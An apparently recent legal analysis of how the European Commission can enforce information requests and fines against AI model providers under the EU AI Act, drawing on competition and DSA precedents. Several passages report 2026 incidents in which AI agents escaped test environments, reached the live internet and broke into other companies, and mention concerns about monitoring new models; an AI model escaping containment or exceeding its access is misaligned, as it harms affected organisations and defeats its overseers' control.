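Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company can ask the General Court to annul an EU act. The act must be intended to have legal effects on others. Since *IBM v Commission* (1981), this has meant that the act must be binding and distinctly change the applicant's legal position. A company normally cannot challenge a preparatory step separately, because it can raise its objections when it challenges the final decision.

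Two cases against the European Data Protection Board, an EU body of privacy regulators, show which acts can be challenged in court. In 2025 the General Court rejected Meta's challenge to an opinion on paid alternatives to targeted advertising because the opinion was not binding, according to MLex's *Meta’s appeal against EU privacy watchdogs’ ‘consent or pay’ opinion rejected* (2025). Newman (2025) reports that Meta appealed. WhatsApp had more success challenging a decision that told the Irish regulator how to resolve a case against the company. The General Court had treated the decision as an intermediate step, but the Court of Justice disagreed because the decision bound the regulator and was the Board's final position on the issues before it, according to the court's press release *GDPR* (2026).

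In competition law, a company normally cannot challenge a simple request for information in court, because it can ignore the request without risking a fine. HeidelbergCement, Qualcomm and Meta all challenged binding decisions.

A provider might be able to challenge an Article 91 request in court even though it is titled "Simple request", because the courts look at an act's substance and not its form. If the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring the request, the request creates a duty to supply particular information by a particular date. It is an early step in an investigation, but the courts review binding requests in competition law, which are also early steps. The provider can also argue that barring a challenge would be unfair, because it would have to refuse to answer and risk a fine before a judge would consider whether the questions were lawful.

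The Commission could reply that Article 91, unlike the competition rule on binding requests, does not mention a right to judicial review. This argument is weak because the right comes from the Treaty, and legislation cannot remove it. A stronger argument would be that the letter was not binding and that the Commission would have sent a second request before fining anyone. A court might accept this and dismiss the case, but the provider would still benefit, because the Commission could then hardly fine it for ignoring the first letter.

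On balance, a court should hear a challenge to the request if Article 91 provides for only one kind of request and the Commission can punish a company for not replying. The wording of the letter could still change the result, especially if the Commission wrote that the company did not have to reply.

A provider has two months from notification to sue, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. For a request notified on 24 August 2026, this period ended on 3 November. A provider that misses the deadline may still be able to dispute the request when it challenges a fine. The Commission could object that the provider should have sued earlier, but this objection is weaker if it was unclear whether a court would have heard the case.

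Suing does not suspend the duty to reply. The provider has to ask the court separately to suspend the request, and Meta's experience suggests that this brings limited relief. Meta sued on 15 July 2020 and obtained a temporary suspension nine days later. In October the court's president lifted it, except for sensitive personal documents, which remained covered until the data room was in place. By then Meta had handed over almost a million documents. It had gained more by negotiating before it sued. The Commission had cut the number of employees whose files it wanted to search from 58 to three and given the company six more weeks.

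HeidelbergCement won its case five years after it received the questionnaire. A victory that late can still be useful if the investigation is continuing. The Commission cannot use evidence from an inspection if the EU courts have annulled the decision ordering it, and the same should apply to answers a provider gave to an unlawful request.

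## Fines for missing, incomplete or incorrect answers

A provider can be fined under Article 101 of the AI Act for failing to answer an information request properly, even if it has met every other duty in the Act. Article 101(1)(b), in the European Commission's text, covers a provider that "failed to comply with a request for a document or for information" under Article 91, or that "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, described refusing a request or giving misleading answers as "finable on its own" in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

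### The four faults

Article 101 does not define the four faults, so they presumably have their ordinary meanings. Suppose four outside firms have tested a model, one with a copy of its weights and three only through an API. The Commission asks the provider to name every outside evaluator and describe the access each one had.

| Fault | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| Failure to comply | It sends nothing by the deadline, or refuses to answer. |
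| Incorrect information | It writes that all four firms had the weights. |
| Incomplete information | It names three firms and leaves out the fourth. |
| Misleading information | It describes all four correctly and adds that none has reported a serious problem, without mentioning that three have not finished testing. |

All four faults have the same maximum fine, so it rarely matters which one applies. A provider that has searched properly and still does not know something can give a complete answer by saying so.

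An answer has to be true when the provider sends it. In its 2019 decision fining General Electric (*Case M.8436*), the European Commission treated supplying incorrect information as an "instantaneous" infringement, complete on submission. If a company truthfully reports in September that it monitors all use of its model, then stops in December, its September answer does not become incorrect, and Article 91 does not require it to send an update. By the same logic, a company that corrects a false answer a week later has still committed the infringement.

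### Intention and negligence

The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider acts intentionally if it knows that its answer is false or decides not to reply. It acts negligently if it should have known that its answer was false or missing. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under Article 101, but it has fined companies for bad information in merger and competition cases, where the law also uses the words "intentionally" and "negligently".

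General Electric notified the Commission in January 2017 that it wanted to buy LM Wind Power, a maker of wind turbine blades. It wrote in the notification form that it had no offshore turbine in development more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt one, but it was already offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine. One of those customers wrote to the Commission about the larger turbine nine days after the notification. General Electric withdrew the form, filed a corrected one, and received approval in March. Two years later the Commission fined it €52 million for the incorrect information in the first form.

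General Electric argued that the mistake was inadvertent. The Commission found it negligent, for several reasons:

- the form's questions were standard ones, and the company had answered them in earlier mergers;
- it had described its competitors' future turbines at length, so it had understood what the questions were about;
- Commission officials had asked about its plans repeatedly and explained why they mattered;
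- the form warned about fines, and its lawyer had signed it.

The company also argued that officials should have asked more questions if they had doubts. The Commission replied that it was General Electric's duty to provide correct information, and that officials often had no other way to learn about products in development. The Commission likewise often has no other way to learn about AI laboratories' unreleased models.

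The Commission did not accept General Electric's reliance on its lawyers as a defence, citing a General Court judgment that a company cannot escape a fine because its lawyer gave it wrong advice. This defence would be even weaker for a provider under the AI Act, because Article 91 makes clients fully responsible for the information their lawyers send.

Facebook's case shows that what a company's staff know can count against it. When it bought WhatsApp in 2014, Facebook told the Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), the matching had already been possible in 2014 and Facebook staff had known it.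 The Commission concluded that Facebook had been "at least negligent". An AI company's legal department would therefore be unwise to answer questions about a test environment without asking the engineers who run it.

Facebook gave the false information twice, in its notification form and in reply to a request for information. The Commission counted these as two infringements and set one overall fine. Neither Facebook's nor General Electric's false statements changed the result of the merger review. The Commission fined both companies anyway, because it wants to be able to rely on what companies tell it. A provider could likewise face a fine for a false answer about its copyright policy even if the policy itself was lawful.

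A small company that has never dealt with the AI Office would have a better defence than General Electric, especially if the question was ambiguous. It would also help if the company had asked officials what they meant. In September 2025, the Commission fined Eurofield, a French maker of artificial turf that had not asked, for an incomplete reply. According to White & Case's *European Commission imposes first ever fine for incomplete reply to information request*, the Commission considered that Eurofield should have sought clarification if it was in doubt, since officials had already warned it that an earlier reply was probably deficient.

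### How high a fine can go

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is the higher of the two when turnover exceeds €500 million. The last column of the table shows what the maximum fine would be at 1% of turnover, the rate in competition law and the Digital Services Act.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum under Article 101 | 1% of turnover |
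|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | €2 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | €5 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | €200 million |

The fixed amount makes the limit much harsher for small companies. €15 million is 7.5% of a year's sales for a company with a turnover of €200 million, and it could be more than a start-up with almost no revenue has ever earned. Article 101 makes no exception for such companies, but it requires fines to be proportionate.

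Which year counts as the "preceding" one matters a great deal for a fast-growing company. General Electric gave false information in January 2017, but the Commission used its 2018 turnover, the latest available when it adopted its decision in April 2019. If the Commission does the same under the AI Act, a laboratory whose sales triple between a false answer and the decision will face a maximum fine three times as high.

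Other EU laws set much lower maximum fines for bad information than for the misconduct it may hide. Under the competition rules published by EUR-Lex (2009), the limit is 1% of turnover for bad information and 10% for a cartel. Under the DSA, in the text from the Council of the EU, the limits are 1% and 6%. The AI Act itself sets a lower limit elsewhere, for companies that give false information to a national authority. They can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 99.5*.

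Article 101 of the AI Act, by contrast, sets the same maximum fine for a false answer as for breaking the rules on models. A cartel member that considers only the maximum fines might prefer to lie, because it risks 1% by lying and 10% by confessing. An AI provider has no such reason to hide a breach. It is unclear whether the Commission could impose the full 3% twice, once for the breach and once for the lie.

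Actual fines have been far below the maximum. General Electric's turnover was almost €103 billion, so the Commission could have fined it up to €1.03 billion. It imposed €52 million, about 0.05% of turnover. In Eurofield's case, the Commission started from 0.3% of turnover and took off 30% for cooperation, which left a fine of €172,000 for Eurofield and its former parent company. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the General Electric rate would give a fine of about €10 million and the final Eurofield rate one of €42 million. The Commission may impose larger fines under the AI Act because the limit is higher, but these figures are a more realistic guide to a first fine than the €600 million maximum.

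The differences are larger for small companies. Eurofield's fine implies that it and its parent had a combined turnover of about €82 million, so the maximum fine was around €820,000. The maximum for an AI provider of that size is €15 million.

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider has made under Article 93 or a code of practice. Signing the Code could therefore reduce a fine, although there seems to be little reason for a reduction if the company lied to the Commission.

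Some kinds of cooperation have also reduced fines in the past. Facebook admitted its infringement and waived its rights to see the file and to have an oral hearing, which saved the Commission work. Eurofield and its parent accepted liability, agreed to pay and handed over the missing documents. They also supplied information that the Commission had not noticed was missing, according to the Commission's statement in CDE Almería's *Commission fines Eurofield SAS and Unanime Sport SAS for providing incomplete information*. General Electric apologised, but it turned down a procedure in which it would have accepted the Commission's objections for a reduced fine, and the Commission found no mitigating circumstances. The AI Act's procedural regulation has no settlement procedure, but the Commission could still reward cooperation when it decides what fine is proportionate.

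### Silence after a first request

The warning about fines that Article 91(4) requires does not cover failure to reply. According to Euractiv, a company that does not reply risks a fine only after a second request. A provider that ignored its August letter might therefore conclude that it does not yet risk a fine.

The wording of Article 101 makes it risky to conclude that the Commission cannot fine a provider for failing to answer. The article lists failure to comply with a request separately from supplying incomplete or incorrect information. A provider that sends a bad answer already falls under the second, so it is hard to see what the first would cover if it did not cover failing to answer.

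The Commission can probably fine a company for not answering even if its letter did not warn of such a fine. The power to fine comes from the Act, not the letter, and a company is supposed to know the law that applies to it. Article 91(4) also does not prevent the Commission from adding this warning to its first letter. If it did so in August, the objection that the warning was missing would not apply.

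If it did not, a provider could still cite the omission and the "Simple request" label to argue that it was not negligent. A court might accept that a company new to the AI Act made an honest mistake, or at least reduce the fine. A second letter with a clear warning would remove this defence, which is a good practical reason for the Commission to send one, whether or not the Act requires it.

The Commission sent Eurofield two requests before fining it. Eurofield's reply to the first, a simple request, was incomplete, but competition law does not allow fines for incomplete answers to simple requests. The Commission therefore had to request the information by decision, and it fined Eurofield when that answer was also incomplete. Under the AI Act, it could fine a provider for the first incomplete answer.

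If a provider cannot finish in time and sends nine answers out of ten, stating clearly that the tenth is missing, the Commission could hardly call the reply misleading and would find it difficult to justify a large fine for the gap. Sending nothing may therefore be little safer than sending an incomplete reply, even if the Commission does allow silent companies a second chance.

### Information the Commission did not request

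AI companies also give the Commission information voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly did after their incidents. It is unclear whether the Commission can fine a company for giving false information this way.

Read literally, Article 101 covers false information even when it was not supplied in response to a request. The words "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" do not mention a request, although the words before them do. The DSA punishes false information "in response to" a request, and Article 99(5) of the AI Act punishes it "in reply to a request". The Commission could argue that lawmakers deliberately left such a phrase out of Article 101, since they used one in Article 99(5).

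There are good reasons to read the provision more narrowly. Both parts are in the same point, which begins with requests under Article 91, and Article 91 requires a warning about bad information only when the Commission sends a request. The Commission's own summary of Article 101, which has no legal force, refers to companies that do not properly provide "requested information". The word "incomplete" also makes little sense without a question. If a company tells the AI Office in a meeting about two incidents but not a third, nobody can tell whether its account was incomplete without knowing what it was supposed to cover. Courts are also generally reluctant to read a penalty more broadly than its wording clearly requires.

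The narrow reading is therefore more likely to succeed, though the question is close. General Electric had understated its plans in a call, in draft forms and in other papers before it filed its official notification. The Commission did not test the limits of its powers by treating these earlier statements as part of the infringement. It used them as context, to show that the false statement in the notification was not a clerical error. A false remark in a compliance dialogue could harm an AI provider in the same way if the provider later repeated it in a formal reply.

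The Commission also has other ways to punish a false voluntary statement. Article 101(1)(a) allows fines for breaching the Act's rules, which include the duty to cooperate with the Commission and, for models with systemic risk, the duty to report serious incidents. A company that files a false incident report has probably broken the reporting duty, whatever Article 101(1)(b) means. If officials doubt something a company has told them informally, the simplest solution is to ask again in a request under Article 91, because the Commission could clearly fine the company for a false answer to that request.

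### Periodic penalty payments

Under competition law and the DSA, the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to supply information requested by decision. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could owe up to about €2.7 million a day, or €82 million after 30 days.

Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments once, in a sentence on how to set "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment". The European Commission's procedural regulation mentions them several times, in its rules on limitation periods. But neither text gives the Commission the power to impose them. Neither sets a rate, a starting date or a list of orders they could enforce, all of which appear in the other two laws. Article 101(5) gives the Court of Justice full power to review fines but does not mention periodic penalty payments,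 while the DSA's matching provision covers both.

The mention in Article 101 is almost certainly a leftover from another law or an earlier draft. The article contains other slips, including a missing "take" in the sentence that requires the Commission to "also into account" a provider's commitments. The procedural regulation's rules on limitation periods closely follow the DSA's, which would explain why the phrase appears there too. The Commission could not fill the gap through the procedural regulation, because an implementing act cannot create a new penalty.

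The Commission therefore has no quick way to put financial pressure on a company that refuses to answer. It can treat a long silence as an aggravating factor, since duration affects the amount of the fine. It can also send a new request and fine the company again for ignoring it, but the Commission would have to repeat the whole procedure each time.

### How the Commission imposes a fine

The procedure starts when the Commission opens proceedings under Article 5 of the procedural regulation. By then a provider may have answered several rounds of questions. The regulation sets no deadline for opening or finishing proceedings.

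The Commission must then send the provider its preliminary findings. In a case about a false answer, it would have to identify the statement it considers false and explain why, so that the provider could defend itself. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, and the Commission does not have to consider anything that arrives late. The Commission's March 2026 draft would have allowed only 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

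The reply can be up to 50 pages long, in at least 12-point type with no more than 4,700 characters per page. Annexes that contain only evidence do not count towards the limit. The provider must write in an official EU language and translate any supporting documents that are in languages such as Chinese or Korean. The regulation also requires the reply to be "correct, complete and not misleading". Whether the Commission could fine a provider for false information in the reply again depends on how far Article 101(1)(b) covers information that it did not request under Article 91.

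The procedural regulation does not provide a right to an oral hearing. Companies in merger cases have that right, although General Electric declined to use it. A provider accused of negligence might therefore be unable to have its engineers explain in person how a mistake happened.

After it receives the preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file. This matters especially in a dispute over a false answer, where the evidence may come from a competitor, a customer or a former employee. The provider itself receives the documents that the preliminary findings mention, with other people's business secrets blacked out. The rest of the file normally goes unredacted to a small group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has named. They are not allowed to tell the provider what the documents contain.

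As a result, an AI company's own researchers may not see the evidence they are best placed to assess. The outside experts have one week to ask for a version they can share with the company, and the Commission will agree only in exceptional cases. The file also excludes the Commission's internal papers, its correspondence with national authorities, and the scientific panel's internal documents and correspondence.

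If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by decision. Otherwise, it adopts a decision that sets the fine. If a downstream provider's complaint started the case, that provider can comment before the Commission closes it.

The provider can then challenge the fine in court. EU judges usually check only whether a Commission decision is lawful, but they have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines under Article 101, so they can raise or lower the amount. Going to court probably does not postpone payment for long. General Electric had three months to pay, and if it appealed, it had to provide a financial guarantee or make a provisional payment by the same deadline. Once a decision is final, the Commission has five years to collect the money, and each step it takes to enforce payment restarts that period.

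In earlier cases, the Commission fined Facebook five months after sending its formal objections, and Eurofield ten months after opening the investigation into its reply. It fined General Electric more than two years after the company's false notification. Judging by these intervals, a fine for an answer to the August 2026 requests is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

### Interim measures and reopened cases

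Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including a ban on making a model available on the market. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the Act.

A late or incomplete questionnaire would not normally meet these conditions. They might be met if a model had just escaped from a test environment and its provider refused to say whether the escape route was still open. The Commission could argue that the provider had probably breached its cybersecurity duties and that the danger continued as long as nobody outside the company knew the answer.

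It is doubtful whether the Commission had the authority to give itself the power to impose interim bans on models. The AI Act allows it to adopt detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for evaluations and fining proceedings. A ban on a model is neither, and Article 93 already lets the Commission restrict models under the conditions set out in that article. A provider facing an interim ban would surely raise this in court. The ban would also be difficult to enforce. Competition law and the DSA both allow fines for ignoring interim measures, but Article 101 does not mention them, so the Commission would have to fine the company for the suspected breach that led to the ban.

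The Commission can also reopen closed proceedings under Article 6(2) of the procedural regulation if it based its decision to close them on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It can do the same if the provider breaks its commitments or if the systemic risks from the model change significantly.

Suppose the Commission suspects that a company protects its model weights poorly. It opens proceedings, then closes them after the company reports that only twelve employees can copy the weights. A year later, a whistleblower reveals that the real number was 300. The Commission can reopen the security case under Article 6(2) regardless of how it got the company's figure. It can also fine the company for the false figure if the company gave it in reply to an Article 91 request, but it may not be able to if the company volunteered it.

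### Limitation periods

The Commission has five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine. The DSA also allows five years, but competition law allows only three for faults in answering information requests. A three-year limit would have left the Commission only about a year in the Facebook case, where two years passed before WhatsApp's announcement revealed the problem.

If the conduct continues, the five-year period starts only when it stops. Sending a false answer is a single act, so the period starts on the day the provider sends it. The start date is less clear when a company does not reply. The Commission could argue that the infringement continues until the company replies, and that the period starts only then. The company would respond that it committed the infringement once, when it missed the deadline.

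Any step the Commission takes to investigate the conduct restarts the five-year period for imposing a fine. The procedural regulation lists requests for information, requests for access to a model, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings as such steps. A request on one subject should not restart the period for another, so a letter about copyright would not give the Commission more time to fine a false answer about cybersecurity. The period ends after ten years at the latest, however often it restarts, unless a court case suspends it.

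For example, if a provider sends a false answer in September 2026, the Commission has until September 2031 to fine it. If the Commission sends a new request about the same answer in March 2029, the deadline moves to March 2034. If it then opens proceedings in June 2033, another five years would move the deadline to June 2038, but the ten-year limit sets it at September 2036.

A court challenge by the provider can extend the limit further. Suppose the Commission imposes its fine in June 2036, the provider challenges it immediately, and the court annuls the decision three years later because the Commission withheld part of the file. The three years in court do not count towards the limit, so the Commission has until September 2039, 13 years after the false answer, to correct its mistake and impose the fine again.

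## What the first requests settle for later investigations

Euronews expected the OpenAI and Anthropic cases to set important precedents, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of its October article. An information request cannot be a precedent in the strict sense of a court ruling that later courts follow, because the Commission writes it alone and no judge has to approve it. Even if every provider answered every question it received in August, the Court of Justice could still rule in a later case that some of the questions went too far.

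The August requests matter mainly as a practical precedent, because they give other providers an idea of what to prepare for.

### How far past practice limits the Commission

The Commission may use Article 91 differently next time, as long as it respects two general principles of EU law.

The principle of equal treatment requires the Commission to treat comparable companies alike unless it has an objective reason not to. If it sent the same questionnaire to two similar developers but gave one four weeks to reply and the other one week, the second would have a good argument for an extension. The second developer could not refuse to answer on the ground that the Commission had left a third developer alone, because EU courts do not let a company escape its duties by pointing to another company's unpunished breach. In August the Commission also had a reason for leaving some providers out, since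 it was already talking to them.

The other principle protects legitimate expectations. A company can invoke it if the authority gave the company precise, unconditional and consistent assurances. Euractiv reported that a company that does not reply will get a second letter before it risks a fine, but this is not such an assurance because Euractiv did not attribute it to an official.

Even if the Commission sent second letters for years, it would probably not be obliged to keep doing so. In *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), a case about a cartel in heating pipes, the companies complained that the Commission had fined them more heavily than it used to fine cartels. The Court of Justice held that they could not expect the old level of fines to last. It gave more weight to the Commission's published guidelines. The Commission may not depart from those in an individual case without giving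 reasons compatible with equal treatment.

That judgment concerned guidelines on fines, but its reasoning probably also applies to the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. If so, a provider that disagrees with the AI Office about whether two versions count as one model should cite those guidelines, because they limit the Commission more than anything it wrote to another company in August.

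### What providers can now expect

Virkkunen described the safety questions in the same terms in August and October, so a provider of a model with systemic risk can reasonably expect questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and can draft most of the answers in advance. For other providers, the best available guide is the list Mätzler drew from the requests, which starts with whether the company has checked if its model is general-purpose.

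The Commission's questions become more specific after an incident. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic where the EU was affected, so a laboratory that keeps an incident log would be wise to record where each affected organisation is based. Location matters because the Commission official who spoke to Euronews cited an escape's effect on the EU market as the justification for enforcement.

The order in which providers will receive letters is harder to predict, but a company that did not get one in August should probably expect one if it has published no training-data summary or has ignored informal questions about copyright.

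OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission early and handed over documents, but they still received formal requests, and by late November the Commission had asked for more detail. Talking to the AI Office early may have given the companies more time, but they still had to answer formally. It also gave the Office an earlier account to compare with the formal answer. A company in this position should check that the two accounts agree, and explain any difference before the Office finds it.

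Access to models may follow the same course. Before the enforcement powers began, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI was "proactively offering" access, according to the website of the American radio station KFGO. He said there had been "good exchanges" with Anthropic, but that it was too early to speculate about access. Around the same time, Virkkunen said that access would become mandatory from August "where necessary", Agence Europe reported. If a laboratory declines an informal request for access, the Commission can now follow it with a binding one.

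### What followed, up to December 2026

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings, evaluation, request for measures or fine involving a provider of a general-purpose model. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced any follow-up to the copyright questions or said how many of the companies answered them.

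On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control. According to the European Commission, the panel also discussed recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI, and whether people can still monitor new models. Bot Mutiny cites Euronews as reporting that the experts thought leading laboratories had inadequate cybersecurity and that many incidents might be going unreported.

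Virkkunen confirmed in an interview with the German news agency dpa that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to inside-it.ch's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Several Chinese companies had also received requests, which the article describes as "verbindlich" (binding). If the word reflects what Virkkunen said, it supports the view that providers had to answer even a letter titled "Simple request", but it could equally be the journalist's own.

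Uuk writes that on 16 November the AI Office updated the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies, civil society and other interested groups, on its enforcement work. The Office also presented a review of technical developments, including incidents and the automation of AI research. Uuk's summary includes no new enforcement step. On 18 November the AI Board, an advisory body where the member states sit, heard a similar technical review.

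The AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model. The easiest occasion would be the Board's next regular meeting, due in early March 2027, but an evaluation need not wait for it if the Office can consult the Board in writing. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, as Mätzler notes, so it seems to be preparing to use its power to evaluate models.

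The further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic became public later in November. A few weeks earlier, the panel had discussed one of the subjects they covered, the difficulty of monitoring new models. This suggests that the panel's advice already influences what the Commission asks. It is unclear whether the questions were a second formal request or a less formal follow-up.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc writes that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources also described a possible legal basis, which is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

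The Commission could argue that a company that let an agent reach the live internet had not met its duty under Article 55 to properly assess the risk of an escape, whatever rules applied to the test itself. This would be a more careful argument than claiming that the Act regulates every test. The Commission would still have to show that the duty applied to the model at the time, so the dispute over the testing exclusion would remain. Opening proceedings would not decide that dispute, but any preliminary findings would have to set out the Commission's position on it.

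### The October draft rules for AI systems

The Commission is also preparing to use similar methods on products built with AI models. On 12 October it published a draft regulation on how it will conduct proceedings about the AI systems it supervises directly (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The consultation ended on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year. According to its disclaimer, the draft contains only the preliminary views of the Commission's staff, so the details could change.

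The rules would apply to the AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75. ChatGPT is one of them, because OpenAI makes both the product and its models. National authorities would normally still supervise a French firm's legal research tool built on an American company's model. The European Commission says centralised supervision is meant to spare developers that make both models and systems from fragmented oversight.

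Much of the draft resembles the procedural regulation for models. It has similar rules on protecting business secrets and letting outside advisers see the full file, and the same five-year and ten-year time limits on fines. Six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year period. A company that has prepared for an investigation of its model could therefore reuse much of that work for an investigation of its chatbot.

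The Commission's powers under the two sets of rules differ more. The Digital Omnibus gave it some powers over these AI systems that it does not have over models. According to Rijo, these include inspections and periodic penalty payments, with a daily penalty of 5%, presumably of average daily turnover, as in the DSA. A company could therefore face daily penalties in a dispute about its chatbot but only fines in a dispute about the model inside it.

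These wider powers will have limited use at first. The main rules for high-risk AI systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so until then the Commission can use the powers mostly to enforce the bans and the transparency rules. It is also unclear whether the new powers help with the summer's escapes, because although an escaped agent is an AI system, the exclusion for testing before release covers systems as well as models.

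### The case of X under the Digital Services Act

The Commission's first case against the social network X is a useful comparison because it ran from an information request to a fine. The Commission sent X the first formal request under the DSA on 12 October 2023, about seven weeks after the DSA's duties began to apply to X and five days after Hamas attacked Israel. It asked how X was dealing with terrorist and violent content, hate speech and disinformation. X had six days to answer the questions about its crisis procedures and until the end of October to answer the rest.

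On 18 December the Commission opened formal proceedings, relying partly on X's answers and partly on the company's risk assessment and transparency report. The case had grown beyond the request to include X's paid blue checkmarks, its database of advertisements, and researchers' access to its public data.

In July 2024 the Commission issued preliminary findings on those three additional subjects. It considered the checkmark deceptive because anyone could buy one, although users had learned to see it as a sign that X had verified the account. It also found that the advertising database was hard to search and that X obstructed researchers. In January 2025, more than a year after opening the case, it asked X for internal documents about its recommendation algorithm. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for the three breaches in the preliminary findings. The investigation into illegal content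 and disinformation, the original subjects of the request, continued.

The last column of the table applies the same intervals to the AI Act requests of 24 August 2026.

| Step | Date in the X case | Time since the request | At the same pace under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 12 October 2023 | – | 24 August 2026 |
| Formal proceedings | 18 December 2023 | 67 days | Late October 2026 |
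| Preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 | 9 months | Late May 2027 |
| Fine | 5 December 2025 | Almost 26 months | Mid-October 2028 |

The Commission has already missed the October date. But if it sent OpenAI and Anthropic their first requests in October and opens proceedings in December or January, it will have moved from request to proceedings at about the same pace as with X. The X case slowed down later, when the Commission took almost 17 months to get from preliminary findings to a fine.

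A delay that long would be a bigger problem for AI models than for a social network. X still had its checkmarks and its advertising database when the Commission fined it. By October 2028, OpenAI and Anthropic will probably have replaced, several times over, the models they were testing in the summer of 2026. A fine could still punish the companies and clarify the law, but it would come too late to make those models safer.

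The X case also suggests that the subject of a first request may not be the subject of the first fine. The Commission first reached a decision on breaches that outsiders could largely see, such as a misleading checkmark. The closest equivalent under the AI Act is a missing training-data summary. Proving that a company poorly assessed the risk of an escape, by contrast, requires internal documents and technical judgement. The copyright half of the August requests has attracted less attention than the safety half, but it could lead to a fine sooner, at least for companies whose models are recent enough for the summary requirement to apply.

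The clearest limit of the comparison is jurisdiction. The Commission had formally designated X as a very large platform, so there was little doubt that the DSA's strictest duties applied to it. But OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that the AI Act did not cover the models they were testing, and a court case about that could add years to the process.

The Commission also had stronger powers against X, because it could have imposed periodic penalty payments to force answers. It cannot impose them on a model provider, so a contested investigation could take longer.

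Cooperation could shorten the procedure. X fought the Commission, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported their incidents themselves. In the TikTok Lite case, TikTok agreed to withdraw the app's rewards programme from the EU, and the Commission made that commitment binding 105 days after it opened proceedings. A model provider could offer a similar commitment under Article 93 of the AI Act, such as keeping test environments off the live internet, with outside checks. This might resolve the case much sooner than a fine would.

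### Competing views of the Commission's approach

In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy and safety, called for full enforcement of the rules for advanced models. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined the call. According to Uuk, they want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

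The signatories' most useful point is that the EU should be able to check providers' claims about computing power and test results, because the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. An information request cannot check these claims because it only produces more declarations. A provider that believes its test environment is secure will say so, as OpenAI might have done in June. The Commission needs evaluations, or evidence from outsiders, to find out whether the provider is right.

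Not everyone in civil society has the same priorities. In Bertuzzi's article for Euronews, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology said in August that enforcement "should not be headline-driven". She has since become co-chair of the Advisory Forum, where she can regularly raise this with the AI Office. The Commission's actions since August give her some reason for concern, because all the follow-up it has made public is about hacking and loss of control, and Virkkunen told dpa that the risks are currently concentrated in cybersecurity. Still, a small office can reasonably deal first with models that have already broken into other companies.

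Providers and their lawyers have noticed the change in tone. Mätzler calls the AI Office's approach before August "very cooperative" and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to be ready. His firm sells representation to these providers, so he has a commercial reason to stress preparation, but the course of the OpenAI and Anthropic cases supports his reading. The Office still prefers to talk first, though, so the old and new approaches overlap.

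Some developers want to influence the standard by which the Office judges them. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the companies arguing for industry-led safety standards. Companies know more than regulators about how their test environments fail, so their help would be valuable, but the summer's incidents weaken the case for letting them set the standard alone.

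Other observers stress pressure from the United States. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) warned that the new powers could worsen already tense relations between the Commission and American AI companies. Fortune (2026) described the enforcement team as part of the EU's "tech sovereignty" strategy and noted that the EU had fined large technology companies billions of euros in the preceding week.

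The X case shows that the pressure can be real. Senior American officials condemned the fine as an attack on American companies. Later that month the US government imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and on four people who work against online hate and disinformation.

So far there is little evidence that this has held back the AI Office. It sent its first requests within three weeks of gaining its powers, and American companies were among the recipients. Bloomberg's report that the decision on proceedings could slip to January gives no political reason for a delay. The Commission wants American support for a global agreement on AI and, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, hopes the midterm elections have made this more likely. Wanting that support could make it cautious about fining an American laboratory, but well-documented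 incidents would strengthen its case for an agreement.

The AI cases may also be easier to defend in Washington than the X fine was, because American regulators are asking similar questions. According to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October. The European Commission has also written to European and Chinese companies, so it can show it did not single out American ones.
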